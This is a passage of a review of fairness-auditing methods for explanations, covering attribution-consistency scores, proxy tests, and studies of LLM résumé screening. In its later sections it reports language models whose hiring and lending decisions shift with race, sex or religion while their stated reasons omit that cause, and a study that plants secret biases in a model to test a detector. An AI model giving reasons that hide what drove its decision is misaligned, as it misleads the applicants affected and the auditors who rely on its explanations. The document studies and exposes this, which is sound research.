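The artificial dataset is a useful test because its labels depend only on ten merit features that are unrelated to the protected attribute, so the labels contain no discrimination for a network to learn. Of the other ten inputs, five are proxies, whose averages differ between the groups by half a standard deviation, and five are noise. The ordinary network predicted the labels almost perfectly, so it must have relied mainly on the merit features.

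It still had a CEC score of 0.293, and Popoola and Sheppard put 38.9% of cases in regime B. They attribute this to moderate bias "embedded by design", but imperfect matching is a simpler explanation. Close matches on ten features are hard to find. With about 2,000 candidates and independent, normally distributed features, the nearest match is typically around 1.8 standard deviations away, while a typical person is only 3.2 from the average. If the model weighs all ten features equally, that distance alone produces a CEC score of about 0.28.

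This would also explain why the penalty hardly helped, lowering the score only from 0.293 to 0.275. A drop this small would be expected if most of the score came from differences between people that an accurate model has to use.

The shares in each regime depend on the cut-off above which two explanations count as different and a person is put in regime B rather than A. The paper states no cut-off, so readers cannot tell whether 67.9% reflects a strict standard or a lenient one. A natural choice would be the score that most pairs from the same group stay below, but finding that score also requires the missing comparison.

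### What the training penalty changes

For a hiring model *S* + *wU* and people matched on skill, the CEC score falls to zero as *w* does. The penalty therefore pushes the model to stop using the university score, which is the right result if that score is a proxy. It would also push the model to drop a useful input unrelated to sex if the matching leaves that input out. Training on the merit features alone is a simpler way to remove such inputs. Popoola and Sheppard do not report such a model, so it is unclear whether the penalty achieves more than deleting inputs would.

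A model can also reduce the penalty by making its decisions less informative. In one German Credit experiment, the researchers added the CEC penalty to the prediction error and left out the penalty for unequal error rates. Regime B fell from 70.5% to 21.0%, and the gap in error rates between men and women fell from 0.26 to zero. They take this as a sign that consistent explanations promote equal outcomes.

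There is a less encouraging explanation. The paper reports the model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of approved applicants who are good risks) with recall (the share of good risks whom the model approves). About 70% of the applicants in German Credit are good risks. A lender that approved everyone would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

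This is exactly the F1 score the paper gives for the model. Approving everyone also makes the gap in error rates zero. The model had very likely stopped rejecting anyone, although its scores still varied between applicants. The paper mentions that very strong penalties led to nearly constant predictions.

The claim that penalising unequal error rates alone can make hidden bias slightly worse is based on the same experiment, in which regime B rose from 70.5% to 71.4%. All the percentages in that experiment correspond to whole numbers of people in a test set of 210, and if that was its size, the rise was two people.

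For the same reason, F1 is a poor measure of how much the penalty reduces performance on German Credit. The ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.826 and the fully penalised one 0.815, and neither did much better than approving everyone. The fall in AUC from 0.735 to 0.693 is more informative, though the penalised model's AUC varied widely between splits.

### Flipping the protected attribute

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, avoid imperfect matches by using an attribute flip. Their score, EDiff, is

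EDiff = sum over inputs of the average of | φᵢ(*x*, *A* = 0) − φᵢ(*x*, *A* = 1) |

where φᵢ is the attribution of input *i* and the average runs over everyone in the data. The counterpart differs from the real person only in the attribute, so ordinary variation between people cannot raise the score. To calculate attributions quickly enough for use in training, the researchers used FastSHAP, a neural network that learns to estimate SHAP values in a single step.

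In the hiring example, EDiff is zero for *S* + 0.6*U* because the model does not use sex as an input. For the openly biased model *S* + *A*, marginal SHAP attributes −1 to sex for a woman and +1 after the flip, so EDiff is 2. In any model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, EDiff is the size of the weight on the protected attribute times the size of the flip. For *g*, the corrected model from the previous section, EDiff is 0.72. Like any flip test, it therefore rates *g* worse than the model with the proxy.

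Germino and colleagues accept that a model may have to treat groups differently to correct for bias in society, and look for the smallest difference that achieves this. They trained networks on nine datasets, among them German Credit, Adult and a set of law students, with a combined penalty for inaccuracy, unequal rates of positive predictions and EDiff. They then ranked nine methods on each measure, with 1 as the best rank:

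| Training method | Average rank on EDiff | Average rank on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6.05 | 2.67 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 7.45 | 6.88 |
| EDiff only | 2.49 | 7.92 |
| All three goals | 3.21 | 4.67 |

Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second network that tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictions, came last on EDiff. The network trained on EDiff alone came first, but it was the worst at ranking cases correctly. In a separate comparison, a network trained only to equalise positive predictions also did well on EDiff but had no predictive value. A model that gives everyone the same score would get a perfect result on both EDiff and CEC, so neither means much without a measure of accuracy.

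The law student example shows what EDiff can detect. Two models of whether students would pass the bar exam predicted almost equal pass rates for men and women, with gaps of 0.0003 and 0.0027. The adversarially trained model had an EDiff of 0.43, while the model trained on all three goals had 0.03. The attributions showed that the adversarial model lowered men's scores directly because of their sex, which offset their advantages on other inputs. Comparing pass rates would not have revealed this. The example comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the best and worst models as an illustration.

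In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard describe EDiff as the most direct test of stability because it holds everything but the attribute fixed. For the same reason, it misses latent proxies.

### Comparing matched groups

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, compare sets of explanations instead of individual pairs. They pick 50 people at random from each group and find the most similar person in the other group for each of them. This produces 100 matched pairs, which they separate into two sets of explanations, *E*₁ and *E*₂, one for each group. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the two sets differ:

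MMD² = average similarity within *E*₁ + average similarity within *E*₂ − 2 × average similarity between *E*₁ and *E*₂

If explanations differ as much within a group as between groups, the result is close to zero. The researchers then shuffle the group labels many times and record the proportion of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. They use this proportion, called a p-value, as their score and consider a model unfair if it is 0.05 or lower.

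This design includes the within-group comparison that CEC lacks. Two women or two men with different university scores would have different explanations, and shuffling the labels accounts for this.

The team tested the score on eight real datasets and one artificial one. For each, they built a "fair" model using only inputs weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and an "unfair" model in which that attribute had opposite effects for the two groups. The unfair models all scored 0.012 or lower, while the fair ones scored 0.943 or higher on every dataset except German Credit.

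The close agreement in these results is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the protected attribute's SHAP values both to identify the unfair models and to calculate their score. In a more demanding test, they raised the weight on the protected attribute in 50 small steps, and the score fell steadily.

On German Credit, the fair model scored only 0.525. The test set had 200 people, and many of the matches were poor. When Wang and colleagues looked for matches among all 1,000 people, the average distance between matched people fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the score rose to 0.708. They recommend having at least 1,000 people to choose from. The CEC results may have the same problem, because the highest CEC score for an ordinary network also came from German Credit, where matching by group and outcome leaves even fewer candidates.

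This method's weakness is that it matches people on all their inputs, including any proxies. The model *S* + 0.6*U* would therefore pass, as it did in the previous section when the university score counted as merit.

Something similar may have happened with the models that Wang and colleagues built to be fair. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the fair model scored 1.000, although its rate of positive predictions differed by 18 percentage points between African Americans and others. Its inputs could correlate with race by up to 0.2, as strongly as each of the fourteen weak proxies in the hiring example. The score cannot show whether the weights on those inputs were justified, because it compares people with the same values for them.

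Very strong proxies are an exception. In the artificial dataset, one input was almost a copy of the protected attribute, so nobody in one group could be matched with someone in the other who had a similar value. When the researchers applied the test to each input's attributions separately, it always flagged the protected attribute and its near-copy. On Adult, it always flagged sex and the relationship column, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". Retraining without the flagged inputs lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the nine datasets and made the models' rates of positive predictions more equal across groups.

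The three scores therefore give different verdicts on the same hiring models:

| Score | Counterpart | *S* + *A* (uses sex) | *S* + 0.6*U* (uses a proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC, zero baseline | Man with equal skill and a university score of 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| EDiff | Same person with sex flipped | 2 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues' p-value | Men with equal skill and equal university scores | near 0 (fails) | near 1 (passes) |

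All three scores detect the open use of sex. Only CEC reacts to the proxy, and it does so because the matched people have different proxy values, which could also be true of two women. The scores also rank models differently on real data. In Germino and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained only on EDiff ranked first on EDiff but second to last on Wang and colleagues' measure.

### How much explanations vary for the same person

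Running SHAP software again can change the explanation even for the same person. The software usually fills in unrevealed inputs from a random sample of other people, and it tries only some of the possible combinations of inputs when there are many. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by explaining each prediction five times with the same model, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time.

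The datasets included German Credit, Virginia income data, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 45,000 borrowers. A neural network designed for tabular data was the least stable of the five model types. Its three most important inputs differed between two runs in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 24% on the income data, and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, even the single most important input changed in 43% of comparisons.

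The explanations were especially unstable for one applicant in German Credit, even though the model gave a 94% probability that this person was a bad risk. No input ranked among the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. A bank that ran the software once could have told this applicant that savings mattered most, or it could have named a different input.

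Larger background samples make the explanations more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the sample from 100 people to 1,600 lowered the share of top-three features lists that changed between runs from 49% to 19%. Summarising the background with a fixed number of typical cases made the runs agree much more closely, but at least 78% of the resulting lists differed clearly from those computed with all the training data. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is accurate.

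The size of this variation depends on the measure. When Hwang and colleagues compared the attribution values, the differences between runs were small and almost never exceeded their benchmark for random variation. The rankings still changed because several inputs had nearly equal attributions, so a small shift could reorder them.

Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain CEC scores of 0.3 to 0.6, which depend on the size of attributions. CEC also uses integrated gradients from a fixed baseline, which involve no random sample. Variation between people is a more serious problem for CEC. Sampling matters much more when an auditor compares short lists of main reasons. If a woman's list names savings and her male match's list names credit history, the auditor should first run the explanation method several times on each case, because the woman's own list might change as much from one run to the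 next.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. On German Credit, retraining the same type of model with a different random seed generally changed explanations more than drawing a new background sample did. On the income data and Give Me Some Credit, the background sample mattered more. An auditor of a bank's current model can ignore variation from retraining, because only that model scored the applicant. A researcher who claims that one training method produces more stable explanations than another has to train several models with each method.

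## Stated reasons and word attributions in résumé screening

Unlike the datasets in the previous section, a résumé doesn't put each fact about a person in a labelled column. An applicant's sex can show in a name, a club, verb choice or writing style, so an auditor who wants to know how a female applicant would have fared as a man must first decide which words to change. Employers can also give résumés to a large language model, a program trained to produce text, which can return a decision with reasons in ordinary sentences, but those reasons need not match what caused the decision.

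### Making a counterfactual résumé

The simplest method is to change the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created pairs of applicants with the same education, job history, age and sex, then gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. This keeps the qualifications fixed, but it also leaves every other trace of race in place. Changing the name is the text version of an attribute flip, and any firm that deletes names before screening will pass the test. Veldanda (2026) notes in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* that, besides race or sex, a name can suggest social class, and that some names are much more common than others in the text that models learn from.

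An auditor can instead change the other cues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, then created 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could identify ethnicity from these additions with F1 scores of at least 0.92, and sex with scores of at least 0.91. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but identifying sex took several cues. Its F1 score for sex rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. This method tests proxies that remain after anonymisation, but only those the auditor included, and it leaves the applicant's jobs and degrees unchanged.

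Asking a language model to rewrite the whole text can change more cues, but many small ones can survive. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, instead change the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. They split the embedding into a part from which a weighted sum can predict the protected attribute and a part from which it cannot. They keep the second part and replace the first with the values expected for a text from the other group. This works even when no sensible rewrite exists, but it produces numbers rather than a readable résumé, and it may leave information about the attribute that only a more complex predictor could recover.

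The last method creates a structural counterfactual by generating both résumés from a causal model. If sex affects education in that model, the counterfactual applicant may have a different degree, a difference that changing only the name would never produce.

### What a word attribution leaves out

SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME can assign a number to each word of a résumé. If a model responds to an applicant's sex through the activities, volunteering and hobbies on the résumé, these methods spread that response over many small numbers, as with the fourteen weak proxies in the hiring example.

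Even when the name is on the résumé, its attribution may understate its effect. Suppose a model gives no points for a name alone and 0.5 points for a military career on an anonymous résumé. The same career earns 0.6 points under a woman's name and 0.4 under a man's. With an empty résumé as the baseline, averaging over the two orders gives these SHAP values:

woman: name ½ × (0 + 0.1) = +0.05, career ½ × (0.5 + 0.6) = +0.55

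man: name ½ × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05, career ½ × (0.5 + 0.4) = +0.45

Changing the name changes the score by 0.2, but the name's attribution changes by only 0.1. The other 0.1 appears as a change in the attribution for a military career. A recruiter who saw either list of attributions would think the military career was the main reason for the score.

Concept-based explanations are meant to solve this by giving one number to a whole trait, such as gender or education, however many words express it. To check that number, an auditor needs to know how much the model's output changes when the trait changes.

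### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created test data for this purpose in *LIBERTy*. For CV screening, they specified a causal model in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through traits such as education and work experience. To create an applicant, they draw a value for each trait, choose a persona and a template based on a real personal statement, and have GPT-4o write the text. To create the counterfactual, they keep the persona, the template and the random draws, change one trait, and recalculate the traits that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with random word choice turned off.

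The CV dataset has 998 such pairs. A second dataset has 1,317 pairs of interviews with nurses, which a model uses to predict the risk of workplace violence. A third has 932 pairs of posts describing symptoms, which a model uses to predict a disease. The causal models do not have to match the real world, because the test is whether an explanation correctly describes the model that reads the texts.

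Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) on the generated data and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight explanation methods from four families:

- **Counterfactual generation** has a language model edit the text to change the trait.
- **Matching** looks for similar existing texts that have the other value of the trait.
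- **Erasure** removes information about the trait from the model's internal numbers.
- **Concept attribution** divides credit among traits using Shapley values.

The table shows average results for explanations of single cases. Error distance measures how far an explanation is from the true change in the model's output, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often an explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on an output. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

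| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted traits | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, using a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The poor result for edited texts matters for résumé audits, which often rely on them. Edited texts had done well on an earlier benchmark, where people wrote the correct counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that the language model did well there by imitating human editing, and that its edits fail when the correct answer comes from a causal model. The choice of prompt made only a modest difference. Toker and colleagues call the prompt that let the trait's effects vary the best, but one that held every other trait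 fixed scored slightly better in their table.

They also ranked traits by their overall effect on each model. For GPT-4o on the CV data, the three most important were work experience, education and race. The top three were education, work experience and age with the best matching method, and education, work experience and socioeconomic status with the edited texts. Both rankings included the two qualifications but left race out of the top three. Concept attribution, the only method based on Shapley values, had the lowest average score on this task, at 0.41, though the researchers did not apply it to GPT-4o.

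The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a trait. On the CV data, the responses were:

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the causal model | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 |
| DeBERTa (trained on the data) | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 2.5 (trained on the data) | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 |

Toker and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic traits, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model, and on the workplace-violence data its response to race was 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.484. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also responded less than the trained models to headache and general weakness in the disease data, and developers have no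 reason to make a model ignore headaches. Part of the difference probably arises because these two models never saw the datasets' labels. A low score on the CV data also doesn't prove fairness, since the counterfactual changes education and experience along with gender or race.

### The decision changes

Three findings about language models are easy to confuse: that a decision changes with race or sex, that the stated reasons change, and that the reasons leave out the cause. One résumé in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) illustrates all three. The applicant had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The prompt described Meta's company culture and limited interviews to 20 of more than 200 applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviewing the applicant under the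 name Tamika Williams (she/her) and rejecting the same applicant under the name Todd Baker (he/him).

Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but one pair is not enough to tell why. Race and sex changed together, so either could be responsible. A different White man's name might also have changed the result.

Averages over many résumés are more informative. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real IT résumés and four instructions warning against discrimination. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the gaps between groups were about two percentage points or less. Adding Meta's name, locations and culture produced a gap of 11 points in favour of Black applicants in Mistral Small 24B, and gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked these last three models for brief reasoning before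 the answer, but it returned when they also required candidates to be in the top 10% (a test that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4). Gaps by sex were generally smaller and favoured women. Removing the passages on diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

A proxy had a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Open-weight models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised an internal signal for race, which they had found using separate texts unrelated to colleges.

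Bias is not always in this direction. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed by race, and 13 of those models on 48,048 pairs who differed by sex. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The models released from 2024 to April 2026 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants (by up to 3.0 points) and women (by up to 5.8). Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although GPT-3.5 is the only older model they tested.

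GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. But every model from 2024 or later answered differently for the two names in at least 547 of the Black–White pairs (2.3%). In GPT-5.4-mini, these differences nearly cancelled out, though some applicants would still have received a different answer under another name. The experiment did not compare two White names or two Black names, so it is unclear how many of these differences were related to race.

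In other experiments, men had the advantage. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on their Singapore résumés, and Chinese men most often ranked first. When the models scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Some hobbies may suggest relevant skills, but a smaller test varied only the applicant's language, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested.

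Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models gave women lower scores for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The job titles changed along with the wording, and the prompts stated each candidate's sex. The direction of bias can also vary with the outcome measured. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and suggests that the direction may depend on the task and the wording of the job advertisement.

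Asking a model to explain itself doesn't reliably make it fairer. In the Singapore experiment, asking models for a short rationale before they answered raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in separate scoring, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant, so the data also don't show that rationales generally increase bias.

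### The stated reasons change

Claude Sonnet 4 gave Williams and Baker many of the same strengths, including long experience, leadership and technical skill. It also raised similar concerns about both, but weighed them differently:

| | Tamika Williams | Todd Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Interview | Reject |
| Government and military career | Core IT skills would transfer | Counted against him |
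| Résumé format | A weakness, but not decisive | Counted against him |
| Modern technology | Possible mismatch with Meta's needs | Lacks experience at a modern tech company |
| Race or sex | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some change in the reasons is expected when the decision changes, because a rejection needs different support from an invitation. To test whether race or sex alone changes the reasons, a researcher has to hold the decision fixed.

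Veldanda stated the decision in the prompt and asked five models only to justify it. The 80 scenarios, drawn from hiring, medicine, credit and law, produced 400 pairs of explanations from prompts that differed only in the person described. On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names, though this comes from only 40 pairs. Explanations did not differ significantly by race or age on any of the five measures for which Veldanda reports a direction.

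The headline result is much stronger, with significant disparities on all eight measures, but it comes from a different test, of whether the absolute difference within each pair is above zero. Almost any variation in wording produces such a difference, so comparing two men's names would probably also give a significant result. Popoola and Sheppard's CEC score has the same weakness.

Stated reasons can also stay much the same while the decision changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, with a short description of each. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never cited sex, either before or after the swap. They cited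 traits and skills in 85% of cases before it and 83% after, and age in 62% before and 72% after.

An auditor who compared only the kinds of reasons given would find them fairly stable. Stated reasons lack the safeguard of completeness because they do not have to account for the whole decision.

### The reasons omit the cause

Neither explanation of the military résumé mentions race or sex. Karvonen and Marks checked Claude Sonnet 4's explanations for all 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the demographic cues, and found no mention of race or sex. In that setting, the model favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of either in the brief justifications from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

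This is strong evidence of omission overall, but it doesn't establish the cause in each of the 63 cases. Those cases make up more than half of the 111 résumés, while the average gap was only 10 or 11 points, so some decisions must have been close enough for a small edit to change them, whatever it signalled. The prompts also told the models not to consider race or sex, which may have made them less likely to mention either.

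To call an omission unfaithful, a researcher must first show that the omitted fact had an effect. Matton and colleagues therefore measure two things for each concept in a question:

effect = average change in the model's answers when the concept changes

mention rate = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

The effect is 0 when the answer probabilities stay the same, and it grows the more they change. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates, so it is high when explanations mention the influential concepts most often. On 30 questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, rather than on résumés, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so widely that the order may mean little.

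In one question, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements and the other checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent, or that the answer is undetermined. Each cell gives the effect, then the mention rate:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
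| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth, which had by far the largest effect. GPT-3.5's explanations hardly ever mentioned it, yet the model scored 0.72 because mentioning what the men were doing also raises the correlation. A model can therefore score well overall even when its explanations omit the factor an auditor cares about. For Claude, wealth had almost no effect, so omitting it was not misleading.

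An explanation can omit a cause that isn't prejudice. When the question included the men's wealth, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. Without that information, it often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was no clearer. The mention of wealth seems to have made GPT-4o more cautious, but its explanation left this out.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches automatically for factors that affect decisions but are left out of the explanations. A language model reads a sample of cases and proposes concepts that might affect the decisions, then creates versions of each case with the concept strengthened or removed. A statistical test checks whether the decisions shift in one direction. For pairs of versions that received different decisions, another model checks whether the explanations cite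 the concept. The researchers call a bias unmentioned if the explanations cite it in at most 30% of those pairs, so some explanations may still cite an "unmentioned" bias.

Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 résumé inputs. Five had unmentioned biases of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women, and five had similar biases in favour of applicants with Black-sounding names. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description did not ask for languages. They found similar patterns in loan decisions. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

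When the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B, the method found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. The results on ordinary models are less certain. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the rewritten cases may change more than the intended concept.

The search also produced negative results. Gemma 3 27B showed no unmentioned racial bias in hiring, and only QwQ-32B had an unmentioned bias for Spanish. In a separate test based on an earlier bias benchmark, Gemma 2 9B showed no significant demographic bias. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in university admissions. It often discussed race openly, mentioning one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

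Openness explains only part of Grok's result. The other six models had 30 unmentioned biases between them, and 27 of these did not count as unmentioned in Grok. Grok mentioned the concept in 10 of those cases, and the effect was not significant in the other 17. A model can also mention a trait without admitting its influence. In loan decisions, Grok described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention even if the trait did affect the decision.

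Their check has the opposite problem with proxies. It does not count an explanation as mentioning sex if the explanation cites an activity that mostly women take up. Such an explanation can be accurate and still hide the proxy, as can a word attribution that lists "executed".

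## Tests that look for the proxy directly

An auditor who knows each applicant's sex can look for a proxy directly by examining the inputs, the model's formula, the attributions for many people at once, or how the model's output changes when the inputs change.

### How much one input reveals

The simplest test measures how well a single input identifies members of a group, without using the model. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a version for lenders. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

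The auditor needs the input's values and each person's group. The first step is to divide the values into regions, such as the ten tenths of a numerical input or the categories of a column, and calculate the share of group members in each. The input counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold:

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's share of the data. *B* is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, meaning how many times higher the odds of membership must be inside the region than in the data as a whole.

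If *B* = 19, *T* is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57) = 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require the odds for the smaller group to rise 614-fold, so an auditor using one would find hardly any proxies for small minorities.

In the hiring example, if *e* follows a bell curve, men make up about 96% of the top tenth of university scores, which is just enough to flag the input at *B* = 19. They make up only about 92% of the top fifth, so an auditor who used five regions instead of ten would not flag it. Smaller regions reveal smaller pockets of group members but also produce more false alarms.

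Sharma compared the test with five common measures of association on 10,000 artificial records, with 20% of them belonging to the group and a threshold of 0.826. One input had a cluster of group members in the middle of its range. With the strongest link tested, the highest share was 0.91, above the threshold, even though the input's correlation with membership was only 0.02. Inputs built to have a strength of exactly 19 averaged 0.74 to 0.81, below the threshold, so the test would usually miss a borderline proxy.

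The results on Adult, the American census dataset, show what a separate threshold for each group achieves:

| Value in the data | People | Group | Group's share | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,716 | Male | 100% | 97.5% | Yes |
| Married, living with spouse | 22,379 | Male | 88.9% | 97.5% | No |
| Wife | 2,331 | Female | 99.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Works in a private household | 242 | Female | 94.2% | 90.4% | Yes |
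| Born in Haiti | 75 | Black | 96.0% | 66.8% | Yes |
| Born in Japan | 92 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.6% | 37.9% | Yes |

The test flagged nine countries of birth as proxies for being Asian or a Pacific Islander, and only three of them had a share above 95%. Mutual information, a standard measure of association, ranked birth in the United States above all nine because people born there are less likely to belong to the group. The marriage row shows that a test that looks only for extreme values can miss a proxy. A model could use marriage to favour men among 22,379 people, but the test does not flag marriage because it raises the odds of being male less than fourfold.

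The choice of *B* can change whether an input counts as a proxy. In Californian income data, Sharma set *B* at 3 and found that low educational attainment was a proxy for belonging to "some other race". The cautious estimate of the group's share among people without a high-school diploma was 29%, just above the threshold of 28%. At *B* = 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and the estimate would have fallen below it. Sharma suggests choosing *B* by checking how strongly accepted inputs, such as credit scores, identify each group. A lender that did this could set a standard that all its existing inputs pass.

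Sharma also offers a way to keep a flagged input by adding a correction that makes its values less revealing. With one type of correction, the education input passed well below the threshold and kept about half to three-quarters of its predictive benefit. However, the correction is calculated from the model's other inputs, so a flexible model could in principle learn the formula and subtract the correction. The proxy may therefore have only moved from one input to a combination of inputs.

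The test does not cover combinations of inputs, as Sharma acknowledges. If fourteen weak proxies replace the university score, men make up only about 67% of the top tenth on each proxy, so all fourteen would pass. Together, though, they reveal slightly more about sex than the university score does. The test also flags inputs that the model never uses.

### Proxy use inside a model

To find out whether a model uses a proxy, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, examine its formula. Their program needs the complete model and a dataset that records the protected attribute. It cuts the model into pieces, such as a branch of a decision tree or a term in a sum, and calculates two numbers for each piece:

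association = 1 − [ *H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*) ] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

influence = probability that the decision changes when the piece takes its value from another person, chosen at random

*X* is the piece's output, *Z* is the protected attribute and *H* measures uncertainty, so *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Z* is known. The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The program reports every piece for which both numbers reach thresholds the auditor sets, and a person then decides whether that use is acceptable.

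Datta and colleagues require the association to run in both directions so that a rule doesn't count as proxy use merely because it uses information that predicts race. Suppose a bank approves applicants from one mostly white ZIP code and one mostly Black one. ZIP code predicts race, but the bank's rule doesn't separate people by race.

Suppose the firm in the hiring example interviews everyone who scores above zero, and both skill and *e* follow bell curves. Whether a university score is above zero then has an association of 0.13 with sex, and swapping in another applicant's university score changes the interview decision about 24% of the time. The test would report the university score with thresholds below these values, even if the recruiters had valued universities and ignored sex.

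Looking inside the model can reveal a proxy that is invisible in the outcomes. In another example, a bank favours people from white ZIP codes but hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing, who will probably decline. Approvals are then not associated with race. But the part of the model that checks the ZIP code is still associated with race, and changing that part's value still changes decisions.

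Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four requirements they consider natural. One is that replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it must not make proxy use disappear. Another is that a model whose inputs are all unrelated to the protected attribute must not count as using a proxy. Their own definition therefore depends on how the model's formula is written. Two formulas that always give the same answers can get different verdicts, so a developer could evade the test by rewriting the model.

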